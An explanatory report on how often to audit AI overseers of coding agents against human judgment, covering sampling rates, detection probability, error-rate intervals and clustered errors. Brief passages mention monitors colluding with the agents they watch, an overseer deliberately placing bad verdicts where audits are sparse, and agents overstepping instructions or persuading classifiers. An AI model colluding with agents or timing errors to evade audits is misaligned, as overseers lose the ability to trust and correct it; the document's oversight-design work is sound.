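# How often to check AI overseers against human judgment: audit budgets, sampling rates and detection probability

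## What does it mean to check an AI overseer against human judgment?

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges the outputs or actions of other AI systems. One overseer might read the transcripts of coding agents (programs that write and run software with little supervision) to look for misbehaviour, while another might decide whether a command may run. The overseer's decision on a single case is its verdict, here either "flag" or "pass". To check the overseer, people judge a sample of the same cases and compare their judgments with its verdicts. They use a sample because they have time for only a small share of the cases, and the theory behind the check draws on survey statistics and industrial quality control.

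### Why people hand the judging to AI systems

The main reason is volume. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Their evidence includes testimony, such as an OpenAI researcher's remark that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line.

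Human reviewers run short of attention as well as time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may well deserve approval. But Anthropic also describes a fatigue in which people stop reading what they approve, and it built a classifier to approve or block actions in the user's place. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle.

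*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses company disclosures to estimate how much AI activity people review. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those flagged. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read one in a million or fewer. The paper also estimates that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions are escalated for review. Both estimates rely on voluntary reporting, and the Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

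An AI overseer makes mistakes of its own, so people still need to check its judgments against theirs. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. People who review only the cases the overseer flagged can find false alarms but not the problems it missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore calls for human review of a sample of unflagged cases.

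Many teams check an AI overseer against human judgment only once, before launch. In the usual procedure, as Kim (2026) describes it in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, experts rate a conveniently available set of cases and the team computes how well the AI judge agrees with them. If agreement clears some threshold, the AI judge takes over and the team puts the human ratings aside. Kim objects that a judge can agree with experts and still measure something different, and that agreement varies with the kind of case. One study that Kim cites, on empathic communication, compared experts and AI judges on 21 aspects of a reply. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on weighted kappa, a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An average over all 21 would have hidden the aspects with poor agreement. A test before launch also becomes outdated, since the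 overseer and the cases it sees can both change afterwards.

### An example with numbers

Take an overseer that issues 100,000 verdicts in a week. It flags 2,000 cases and passes 98,000. The organisation running it can afford 500 trusted labels a week, a trusted label being the judgment of a human or expert on a case, taken as the standard. These 500 are the audit budget. The sampling rate r is the number of audits, n, divided by the number of verdicts, N:

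r = n / N = 500 / 100,000 = 0.5%

So people check one verdict in 200. If each check takes ten minutes, 500 checks take about 83 hours, or a week's work for two full-time reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer in advance, and slow the AI agents down or add reviewers when the work exceeds it.

The numbers are invented, but the rate is not outlandish. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), which develops a statistical method for combining AI and human judgments, tests it at human audit rates of 5% to 15%, far more generous than 0.5%. The share of transcripts that people read at Anthropic is thousands of times smaller. (The 100,000 in the example counts every verdict; the 100,000 at Anthropic counts flags alone.)

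### One audit from start to finish

In this report, an audit compares one of the overseer's verdicts with a trusted label. Bodkin and colleagues use the word differently, for "comprehension audits" that test whether staff understand the work that AI did for them.

In a typical case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused parallel copies of a code project. The agent listed the copies on the shared server and issued a command to delete a batch of them. The overseer receives some record of this, and its designers choose what the record contains. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic strips out the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command.

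When the overseer gives its verdict, the system stores the verdict with the case as it stood at that moment. Without this record, a later reviewer would be judging a different case, perhaps one whose outcome is already known.

A random draw then decides whether this case is among the 500 that people will check. The draw takes place after the verdict, so the overseer cannot know which cases will be chosen. In the simplest scheme, every verdict has the same 0.5% chance of selection and no case is drawn twice. The chances may also differ from case to case, provided that the organisation knows what they are. Kim bases the whole method on these known chances, because when the investigator sets the probability of a human rating, nobody has to guess it afterwards, and the resulting estimates stay valid even if the AI's ratings predict the human ones badly. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood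 Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, validity also comes from the randomised audits, and the accuracy of the AI judges affects only how many labels are needed. A hand-picked sample lacks this protection. If reviewers choose passed cases that are quick to read, they will mostly confirm easy passes, a problem that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against.

A person then labels the case without seeing the overseer's verdict. A reviewer who knows that the overseer passed a case may accept that verdict without reading the whole case, and the comparison would then partly measure deference. Flagged and passed cases also need to be mixed, because a reviewer who receives them in separate batches can guess the verdicts. In a loosely similar case, Anthropic's classifier performed worse on a test set of overstepping actions when it could read the agent's messages and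 command results, though people may respond differently from an AI judge. The human label can also be wrong, even when the reviewer hasn't seen the verdict, but for now it counts as correct.

Finally, someone compares the overseer's verdict with the human label. If they differ, the overseer has given a bad verdict; otherwise, the audit has found no error.

### False passes and false flags

Each case has one of two verdicts and one of two labels, so it falls into one of four cells. The table shows invented counts for the week in the example.

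| | Trusted label: flag | Trusted label: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: flag | 1,800 correct flags | 200 false flags | 2,000 |
| Verdict: pass | 98 false passes | 97,902 correct passes | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,898 | 98,102 | 100,000 |

An overseer makes a false pass when it passes a case it should have flagged, and a false flag when it flags a case it should have passed. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A false flag wastes a reviewer's time or delays harmless work, while a false pass may let a database deletion or a hidden flaw in the code go through without anyone checking it.

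Only the totals on the right come from the overseer's own records. A deployed overseer has no answer key, so people would have to label all 100,000 cases to fill in the rest. Researchers who study audit methods avoid this by using questions whose answers are already known. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses multiple-choice exams for AI models. It reveals the correct answers for only a sample of questions, repeats the draw 5,000 times, and measures each estimate's error against the full answer key.

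An error rate is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. In the table, 98 of the 98,000 passes are false, which is 0.1%, but those 98 cases are 5.2% of the 1,898 that should have been flagged. The first figure indicates how far to trust a pass, and the second is the share of dangerous cases that get through. Anthropic uses column totals as denominators when it reports error rates for its classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real benign commands and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. An auditor who samples from the passes measures the share of passes that are false. To work out the share of dangerous cases that get through, the auditor also needs to know how common dangerous cases are.

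Overall agreement is misleading because a broken overseer can still score high. The overseer in the table agrees with the trusted label on 99.7% of cases, but a broken one that passed everything would still agree on 98.1%.

### Three uses for the same labels

Organisations audit for different purposes, and the number of labels that suffices for one may be far too small for another.

Sometimes the aim of an audit is to find a single bad verdict. If an overseer guards against something that should never happen, such as an agent planting a backdoor in the company's software, one confirmed false pass is enough to start an investigation, even without an estimate of the overseer's error rate. The number of audits needed to find one depends on how rare bad verdicts are.

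Measuring an error rate takes more data than showing that errors exist. A manager deciding whether the overseer is fit for a task, or a company reporting to a regulator, needs a figure with a known margin of error. One false pass in a sample proves that false passes exist, but it is little evidence of whether they make up 0.05% of passes or 1%.

Detecting a change in the rate of wrong passes is a separate task because it involves comparing the overseer's behavior over time. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes it as a move from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" It requires a baseline, which is a record of how the overseer behaved when people were satisfied with it, and a rule that people apply repeatedly, as labels come in, to decide whether to raise an alarm. The key measure is the detection delay,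 the time or number of verdicts between the change and the alarm. An overseer should set off the alarm if the share of its passes that are wrong rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, but not if that share has always been 2%, even though 2% is worse and may be unacceptable.

### Drift and sabotage

Drift is an unintended change over time in how often, or in what way, the overseer errs. Xie lists the usual sources for deployed language models: the users, their requests and the documents the system consults change, and developers update the model. Several of these can cause drift without changing the overseer itself. For example, an overseer that was always poor at judging database commands will err more often once the agents begin to work on databases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that judges that are themselves agents can drift more severely, because each decision depends on a longer chain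 of observations and actions.

Sabotage means bad verdicts given on purpose. Pistillo and colleagues mention the possibility that AI monitors collude with the agents they oversee, and an outsider who had tampered with the overseer could produce the same effect. Sabotage differs statistically from drift because a saboteur may place bad verdicts where an audit is least likely, whereas drift produces errors independently of the auditing scheme.

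An overseer can also err because of a long-standing weakness, without having drifted or working against its operators. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had recognised the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A single false pass looks the same in the table whatever its cause, so an audit can show that a verdict was wrong without showing why. The cause matters because revised instructions may correct drift but will do nothing about an overseer that is working against its operators.

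### Four statistical terms

Suppose that false passes have long made up 0.1% of the overseer's passes. The null hypothesis is that this rate has not changed. A statistical test is a rule, fixed before anyone looks at the labels, for when to reject that hypothesis. For example, the organisation might raise an alarm if auditors find three or more false passes in a week's audits.

Even if nothing has changed, an unlucky sample can contain three. The chance of this is the false-alarm rate. A team that accepts a 5% false-alarm rate on a weekly check should expect two or three false alarms a year, and each time people will look for a fault that isn't there.

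Power is the chance that the alarm goes off when something really has changed, so a week without an alarm is reassuring only if power was high. Power depends on the size of the change, and a figure for it is meaningful only if that size is stated. A rise from 0.1% to 5% is much easier to detect than a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Lowering the threshold from three false passes to two raises both power and the false-alarm rate, but collecting more labels can improve one without worsening the other.

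When the goal is measurement, a confidence interval gives a range around the estimated rate. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Anthropic's 17% corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, for which a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Kim lets a study's planner choose the number of labels to achieve either enough power for a test or enough precision, meaning a narrow enough interval. Neither standard corrects for cases that could never have entered the sample, because the interval accounts only for chance variation among those that could. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

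## How likely is a random sample to contain a bad verdict?

Suppose k of the overseer's N verdicts in a week are bad, and reviewers draw n different verdicts at random from the N. The chance that their sample contains at least one bad verdict depends only on N, k and n, and a short counting argument gives it exactly.

### Counting the clean samples

Write C(N, n), read "N choose n", for the number of ways to pick n things out of N. A random draw makes all C(N, n) possible samples equally likely. A clean sample, one with no bad verdict in it, takes all its members from the N − k good verdicts, and there are C(N − k, n) such samples. So

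chance of drawing at least one bad verdict = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

If two of ten verdicts are bad and three of the ten are audited, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain no bad verdict, so the chance of drawing at least one is 64/120, or 53%. Statisticians call the distribution behind this formula hypergeometric. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) extends the same counting to the chance of drawing any given number of bad items. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) uses the formula to find the chance that recounting some batches of ballots turns up at least one batch with miscounted votes.

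Drawing a bad verdict in a sample leads to detection only if the reviewer recognises it as bad. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) attaches this condition to its own detection figures. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees US company auditors, makes the same distinction. Under that standard, evaluating a sample concerns whether errors are proportionately included in it, which is separate from what the auditor does with them.

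### Two shortcuts

The exact formula is awkward to work with by hand, but two approximations are simple and show more clearly what drives the result.

Imagine the audits one at a time. If a share p = k/N of the verdicts is bad, the first audit misses with probability 1 − p. The second misses with almost the same probability, since removing one verdict from 100,000 hardly changes the mix. After n audits:

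share formula: chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n

Now imagine the bad verdicts one at a time instead. Each escapes the sample with probability 1 − r, where r = n/N is the sampling rate, and all k escape with probability close to (1 − r) multiplied by itself k times:

count formula: chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − r)^k

Both shortcuts slightly understate the true chance because they ignore that each good verdict reviewers draw and set aside makes bad ones a little more common among the rest. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which deals with samples from the documents that a search system left out, also notes that the simpler formula gives conservative bounds when a sample turns up nothing.

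The gap is tiny for the overseer but can be large in small populations. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of 100 items, half of them bad, with a sampling rate of 1%. Drawing exactly one item gives a 50% chance of finding a bad one. If each item instead has an independent 1% chance of selection, the count formula is exact and the chance of finding a bad item is only 39.5%, because more than a third of such samples are empty.

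In the running example, with 500 audits of 100,000 verdicts, the formulas give these figures:

| Bad verdicts in the week | Chance that 500 audits include one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 99% | about 300 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 39% | about 2,950 (3% of verdicts) |
| 10 | 5% | about 25,900 (26%) |
| 1 | 0.5% | 95,000 (95%) |

An organisation should count only the kind of error it is looking for as a bad verdict. For the overseer that makes 98 false passes and 200 false flags a week, a sample of 500 contains at least one error of either kind in about 78% of weeks, but a false pass in only 39%.

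### How many audits a given chance requires

To plan an audit, someone has to run the calculation backwards. Let the miss probability be the largest acceptable chance of drawing no bad verdict, say 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to it and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(miss probability) / ln(1 − p)

For a bad share of 1%, that is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1. The reviewers must always round up, so they need 299 audits.

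Bodkin and colleagues publish a table of this kind for their comprehension audits. A failure in those audits is a gap in what staff understand rather than a bad verdict by an AI, but the same arithmetic applies. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last two extend the formula to failure rates closer to an overseer's.

| Share that would fail an audit | 50% detection | 90% detection | 99% detection |
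|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits a quarter have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues consider that small number sufficient because they are concerned with a systematic loss of understanding, which would show up in a large share of the work. At lower failure rates, they say, auditors have to rely on signs of risk to find problems early. For the lowest rates, at the bottom of the table, a fault one-tenth as common takes ten times as many audits.

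### Common faults and fixed handfuls

The chance of detecting a common fault depends on how many audits people carry out, because the share formula includes the number of audits but not the total number of verdicts. For a fixed handful of bad verdicts, the count formula uses r, the number of audits n divided by the number of verdicts N, so the chance of detection depends on the fraction people audit.

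If the overseer's workload doubles to 200,000 verdicts a week while the audit budget stays at 500, the chance of detecting a bad verdict remains 39% when 0.1% of verdicts are bad. When only ten verdicts are bad in both cases, the chance falls from 5% to 2.5%. An organisation that keeps its audit budget fixed while AI output grows is therefore as likely as before to detect a general decline in the overseer, but less likely to detect rare bad verdicts.

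Karamuk and colleagues show the same thing with the sampling rate held at 10%. The chance of drawing at least one of ten bad items is 67% in a set of 100 and 65% in a set of 10,000, even though the sample grows from 10 items to 1,000.

Nuclear inspection provides an example with physical stakes. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a plant's operator has falsified the records of some containers to hide the removal of uranium or plutonium. IAEA (1982), in its technical manual on safeguards, derives the number of inspections from the hypergeometric distribution and simplifies it to

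n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the miss probability and d the number of falsified containers. This is the count formula solved for n. In the manual's example, a plant stores 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing that 1,500 kg is gone. Someone who empties containers completely must falsify 75 of them, and the formula gives 470 inspections. The same plant holds another 47,760 items of 5 kg each. Taking 1,500 kg from these means falsifying 300, and the formula gives 475 inspections. With four times as many items the inspectors do almost the same work, since the falsified share is about 0.6% in both cases. Had only 75 of the 47,760 been falsified, they would have needed about 1,870.

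The simplified formula is accurate enough for the purpose. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that it requires at most three more inspections than the exact formula in any case relevant to safeguards.

A thief might also take a little from many containers. If he removes a fifth of the uranium from each one he opens, he has to open 375 of the 12,000, and 96 inspections suffice, but inspectors then need instruments that can detect a 20% shortfall. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, develops this into a general scheme that uses crude measurements on a large sample and increasingly sensitive ones on smaller samples.

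Nuclear inspectors know how many bad items to plan for, because a bomb requires a certain amount of material and each container holds a known part of it. Election auditors plan for the smallest miscount that could have changed the winner. Most AI overseers have no comparable number. Where the harm builds up over many bad verdicts, as with careless reviews of routine code, an organisation can pick a tolerable number and calculate the audit rate from it. Where a single false pass could be disastrous, k is 1 (the last row of the first table), and random auditing cannot protect against it at any affordable rate.

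A small random sample may still catch an overseer that keeps making the same error. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, each bad verdict has a 1 in 200 chance of being sampled, so the first one reviewers draw is, on average, the 200th. Half the time they draw one by the 139th, but one time in twenty nearly 600 get through first. The average wait is about two weeks if there are 98 false passes a week, and 20 weeks if there are ten.

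### What a clean sample is worth

Reviewers often find no bad verdicts in a sample. This means bad verdicts are probably uncommon, but it does not rule them out. NAPPO, the North American plant-protection organisation, tells inspectors that checking shipments for pests has the same limit, because sampling can only show, with a stated confidence, that the infestation level is below some figure.

The share formula supplies the figure. Ask which bad share would produce a clean sample of n only 5% of the time:

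(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n audits find no errors, 3/n is an upper bound on the error share at 95% confidence. After 500 clean audits the bound is 0.6%, so 600 of the week's 100,000 verdicts might still be bad. Four clean weeks, with 2,000 audits in total, lower the bound to 0.15% if the overseer did not change during that time. As with any confidence interval, the 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated samples, not the probability that this particular overseer's error share is below the bound.

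Financial auditors use this reasoning in a standard procedure called discovery sampling. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a 1992 manual from the audit office of the US Congress, recommends it for detecting fraud and the avoidance of internal controls, which auditors expect to be very rare. The auditor chooses an intolerable error rate and the desired probability of finding at least one error if the rate is that high, then looks up the sample size. For 500 items, an intolerable rate of 1% (five errors) and a 95% probability, the sample size is 225. The auditor examines items one by one and can stop at the first error, so a population with many errors usually takes less work to audit. If 1% of the overseer's verdicts were bad, reviewers would reach the first bad one after about 100 audits on average.

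Finding one error does not prove that the error rate is at least the intolerable rate, though GAO also claims it does. According to the manual's table, a sample of 225 has a 45% chance of including an error even if only one of the 500 items has one. Finding an error still justifies extending the review, as GAO recommends.

Clients tend to find the sample sizes excessive. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, describes people who ask for 95% confidence that 1,000 items contain at most ten defective ones, then balk at answers like "300". The report proposes a considerably smaller sample by taking into account that auditors normally expect an inventory to be in order, which the usual calculation ignores. This is risky for an AI overseer, because an organisation that audits to find out whether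 the overseer is still reliable would be assuming part of the answer.

### Allowing some errors

Discovery sampling treats a single error as a reason to act, but most overseers have a low error rate that people already accept. If 0.1% of verdicts are normally bad, a rule that allows no errors in a weekly sample of 500 would trigger an alarm in 39% of weeks.

Industrial inspectors deal with this by acceptance sampling. They draw n items from a batch and accept it if the sample contains at most c defective ones, c being the acceptance number. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, the documentation of a statistics program, bases the chance of acceptance on the binomial distribution, which adds up the chances of drawing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c:

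chance of acceptance = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from 0 to c

When c = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n, so discovery sampling is the strictest special case. A plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true bad share p. Each column of figures below gives points on one such curve for 500 audits.

| True share of bad verdicts | Accepted if c = 0 | Accepted if c = 1 | Accepted if c = 2 |
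|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.3% | 22% | 56% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 29% | 54% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 4% | 12% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the tolerable share of bad verdicts and then drop straight to zero. Real curves slope, which creates two risks. The producer's risk is the industrial term for the false-alarm rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch that is not good enough. If a share of 0.1% is tolerable and 1% is not, the plan with c = 2, which raises an alarm at three bad verdicts, has a producer's risk of about 1% and a consumer's risk of 12%. With c = 1, the producer's risk is 9% and the consumer's risk is 4%.

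Allowing errors in the sample means more audits are needed. A 95% chance of rejecting an overseer with 1% bad verdicts requires 299 audits if no errors are allowed, about 470 if one is, and about 630 if two are. The nuclear inspectors chose to allow none to keep the number of inspections down. The international standard ISO 28596 (ISO, 2022) offers a compromise for audits in which each inspection is expensive. The auditor accepts if the first sample has no errors, rejects if it has many, and otherwise draws a second sample and decides on the combined total. The standard also permits smaller samples where prior trust is high, which raises the same difficulty as the Livermore proposal.

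Ready-made sampling plans from industry are of limited use for rare errors. GAO reprints one for batches of 50,001 to 100,000 items with a sample of 505, nearly the same as the overseer's budget. The plan allows up to 15 errors in the sample, and the risk of wrongly accepting a batch falls to 10% only once 4.2% of the items are defective. At that rate an overseer would give 4,200 bad verdicts a week, which would often be far too many to tolerate. GAO also warns that acceptance sampling assumes a continuous stream of similar items, such as ball bearings or artillery shells. An overseer's verdicts arrive in a stream, but the items it judges can be as different as a database command and an essay.

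### Errors that come in clusters

Bad verdicts often occur together. An overseer that misreads one step of a coding session may misread the following steps too. If reviewers draw each verdict separately from the whole week, this makes no difference: the exact formula counts bad verdicts and takes no account of where they lie. (An overseer that deliberately places its errors where people audit less is a different problem.)

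If bad verdicts cluster within sessions, auditing whole sessions makes it less likely that a sample will contain one. Reviewers may want to audit whole sessions because a person who has read a long session to judge one verdict can judge the rest with little extra effort. Suppose the 100,000 verdicts come from 10,000 sessions of ten, and the reviewers spend their 500 audits on 50 whole sessions. If 1% of verdicts are bad and they fall independently, the chance of finding at least one is still 99%. But if the bad verdicts fill 100 sessions and the other sessions have none, auditing all ten verdicts in a session reveals no more than auditing one. The 500 audits are then no more likely to find a bad verdict than 50 audits from different sessions, and the chance is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%.

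Real clustering usually lies between these extremes. A common model, the beta-binomial, draws each group's error share from a distribution around the overall average. If the correlation between two verdicts in the same session is 0.1, the chance of detection in this example is 97%, hardly lower than without clustering. The international phytosanitary standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* uses the hypergeometric formula for small shipments, binomial or Poisson formulas for large ones, and the beta-binomial where pests are likely to gather in a few boxes. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* also has a separate method for clustered pests. Bodkin and colleagues assume that failures are independent, so their 17 audits would give less than a 99% chance of detection if the auditors took several pieces of work from one team.

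Faults can also cluster in time. Suppose an overseer gets 10% of its verdicts wrong in one week out of ten and none wrong in the other nine, for an overall error rate of 1%. Reviewers who carry out 500 audits in a single randomly chosen week have a 10% chance of finding a bad verdict, because they will usually pick a week with no errors. If they instead audit 50 verdicts in each of the ten weeks, the chance is above 99%.

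## How many human labels does it take to measure an overseer's error rate?

A clean sample gives only an upper limit on the error rate. To report the rate itself, an organisation needs enough labels for the sample to contain several errors. If auditors check n random verdicts and find that a share p of them is bad, the textbook 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Writing E for the margin of error and solving for n gives the number of labels:

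n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

For an error rate of about 2% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.0001, or about 750 labels. That is a week and a half of the audit budget in the running example. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,350 labels, or 31 weeks of the budget.

In both cases the margin of error is half the error rate, and the sample contains about 15 errors on average. When errors are rare, relative precision depends on how many the auditors find. To get the margin down to a tenth of the rate, they would need to find nearly 400.

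### Intervals for rare errors

The textbook interval is unreliable when a sample contains only a few errors. After 500 audits with no errors, it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the overseer makes no errors. Two other intervals avoid this problem. The Wilson interval contains every candidate error rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The exact interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a standard error.

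| Errors in 500 audits | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.76% | 0% to 0.74% |
| 1 | −0.19% to 0.59% | 0.04% to 1.1% | 0.005% to 1.1% |
| 3 | −0.08% to 1.3% | 0.2% to 1.7% | 0.1% to 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.8% to 3.2% | 1.1% to 3.6% | 1.0% to 3.6% |

(The rule of three gives 0.6% for a clean sample because it puts the whole 5% risk on one side.)

If the true error rate is 0.1%, the textbook interval from 500 audits contains it in only 39% of weeks, the Wilson interval in 91% and the exact interval in 99%. The exact interval is therefore the safer choice for very rare errors.

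Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many such methods in simulations of small AI evaluations, with samples of 15 to 100. He recommends the Wilson interval for yes/no data and strongly advises against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed one. The bootstrap can fail when errors are rare, because a sample without errors yields only new samples without errors.

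### High agreement with few problems found

When most cases are harmless, an overseer's agreement with people comes almost entirely from easy passes. Recall, the share of real problems that the overseer flags, is more informative but takes far more labels to measure. Teams often report agreement instead.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, compared language models with small human panels on the same minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. Researchers use such pairs to test language models, but some pairs are doubtful because native speakers do not share the intended judgment. About 20 crowd workers had judged each of 348 English pairs, and in 19 of the pairs at most half the workers chose the intended sentence. Tang and Qu had three language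 models choose the better sentence in every pair and counted a pair as flagged if the model picked the unintended one. They scored the models and the panels against the workers who were not on the panel.

| Who checks | Agreement with the human majority | Problem pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93% | 44% |
| Each of three AI models | 94–95% | 9–20% |
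| Majority of the three AI models | 95% | 11% |

The AI models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, yet missed most of the problems. They rarely contradicted the intended answer, which was usually right. When Tang and Qu had the models rate each sentence separately, the models found 38% to 52% of the problem pairs but raised many more false alarms.

These recall figures are rough because they come from only 19 problem pairs. Finding four of the 19 gives a Wilson interval of 9% to 43%. The gap between the models and a single person was much smaller on a larger set in Quebec French, where the models found 38% to 46% of the 112 problem pairs and the person found 50%.

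Averages computed from AI verdicts alone can mislead even when agreement with human labels is high. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, comparisons based on uncorrected AI scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". An AI judge can agree closely with humans and still have a small, consistent bias, which over many cases looks like a real difference. For yes/no verdicts the risk falls as agreement rises, but at a kappa of 0.81 about 37% of Arawjo's tests still gave false positives, when only 5% should have.

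### Sampling the passes

To measure recall, auditors have to find out what the overseer missed, and everything it missed is among its passes.

Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those they must hand to the other side. They call the documents that a search leaves out the null set, and the share of the null set that is relevant its elusion. They estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the null set. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required this test in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over drug prices. The drug company called the test expensive and burdensome but offered no evidence. The court found that this sampling was a reasonable way to learn how many relevant documents the keyword search had missed, and that it was proportionate to the stakes.

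The plaintiffs had asked for 95% confidence and a margin of two percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents if nothing is known about the rate in advance. For an overseer, elusion is the share of passes that are false. That share is 0.1% in the running example, so a margin of two points would be useless.

A later patent case in the same court, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023), shows how hard elusion tests are to interpret when relevant documents are rare. One company sampled 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. Favro, the special master whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over emails, estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained among 662,502, but an exact interval runs from roughly 70 to 2,000.

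Another search term then turned up 28 relevant documents that were not in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered the company to review the results of another search. The order may well have been right, but missing these documents did not mean the sample was faulty. It covered 0.4% of the null set, so it had an 89% chance of missing all 28. If hundreds of relevant documents remained, as the test suggested, a well-chosen search term could easily find 28 of them.

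Favro mentions 2% as an example of a benchmark below which parties may agree to stop searching. That would be far too lenient for the overseer in the example, because only 1.9% of its cases should be flagged, so an overseer that passed everything would meet the benchmark. Elusion has to be compared with the number of problems the overseer catches. With 98 false passes and 1,800 correct flags, it misses 5% of the problems, but it would miss half if it had made only 98 correct flags.

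Estimating this share takes many weeks of audits. Suppose auditors use ten weeks' audit budget to check passes, find five false ones in 5,000 audits, and already know that about 1,800 flags a week are correct. The exact interval for the rate of false passes (elusion) is 0.03% to 0.23%, or about 32 to 229 false passes a week. The overseer therefore misses between 2% and 11% of the problems, provided it did not change during the ten weeks.

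### Combining AI verdicts with human labels

The calculations so far use the overseer's verdicts only on cases that people also labelled. Its other verdicts, more than 99,000 a week, also carry information about how common violations (cases that should be flagged) are. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use these verdicts without assuming they are correct. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, which they call the "difference estimator".

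Start with the average of the AI verdicts over all cases. The overseer flags 2,000 of 100,000, so the uncorrected estimate is 2.0%. Next, take the 500 randomly chosen cases that people labelled and calculate the average gap between the AI verdicts and the human labels. If the overseer flagged ten of them and people flagged nine of those ten and no others, the gap is 1/500, or 0.2 points. Subtracting it gives a corrected estimate of 1.8%:

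estimate = average AI verdict on all cases − average of (AI verdict − human label) on labelled cases

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the gap / n + variance of the AI verdicts / N)

In this example the margin is 0.4 points. The human labels alone would also give an estimate of 1.8%, but with a margin of 1.2 points. The gap between verdict and label varies much less from case to case than the label itself, so the same 500 labels measure the gap more precisely.

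People must label a random sample of cases. Arawjo adds that nobody may use those labels to improve the AI judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on the labelled cases than it is on the rest.

Arawjo illustrates the correction with constructed data in which an AI judge favours long answers. The judge's agreement with people was high, at 0.83, but its scores for 60 pairs of answers showed no difference between a wordy version and a plainer one. With human labels for 15 answers of each version, the corrected estimate put the plainer version 1.43 points ahead on a 25-point scale, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The true difference was 1.5.

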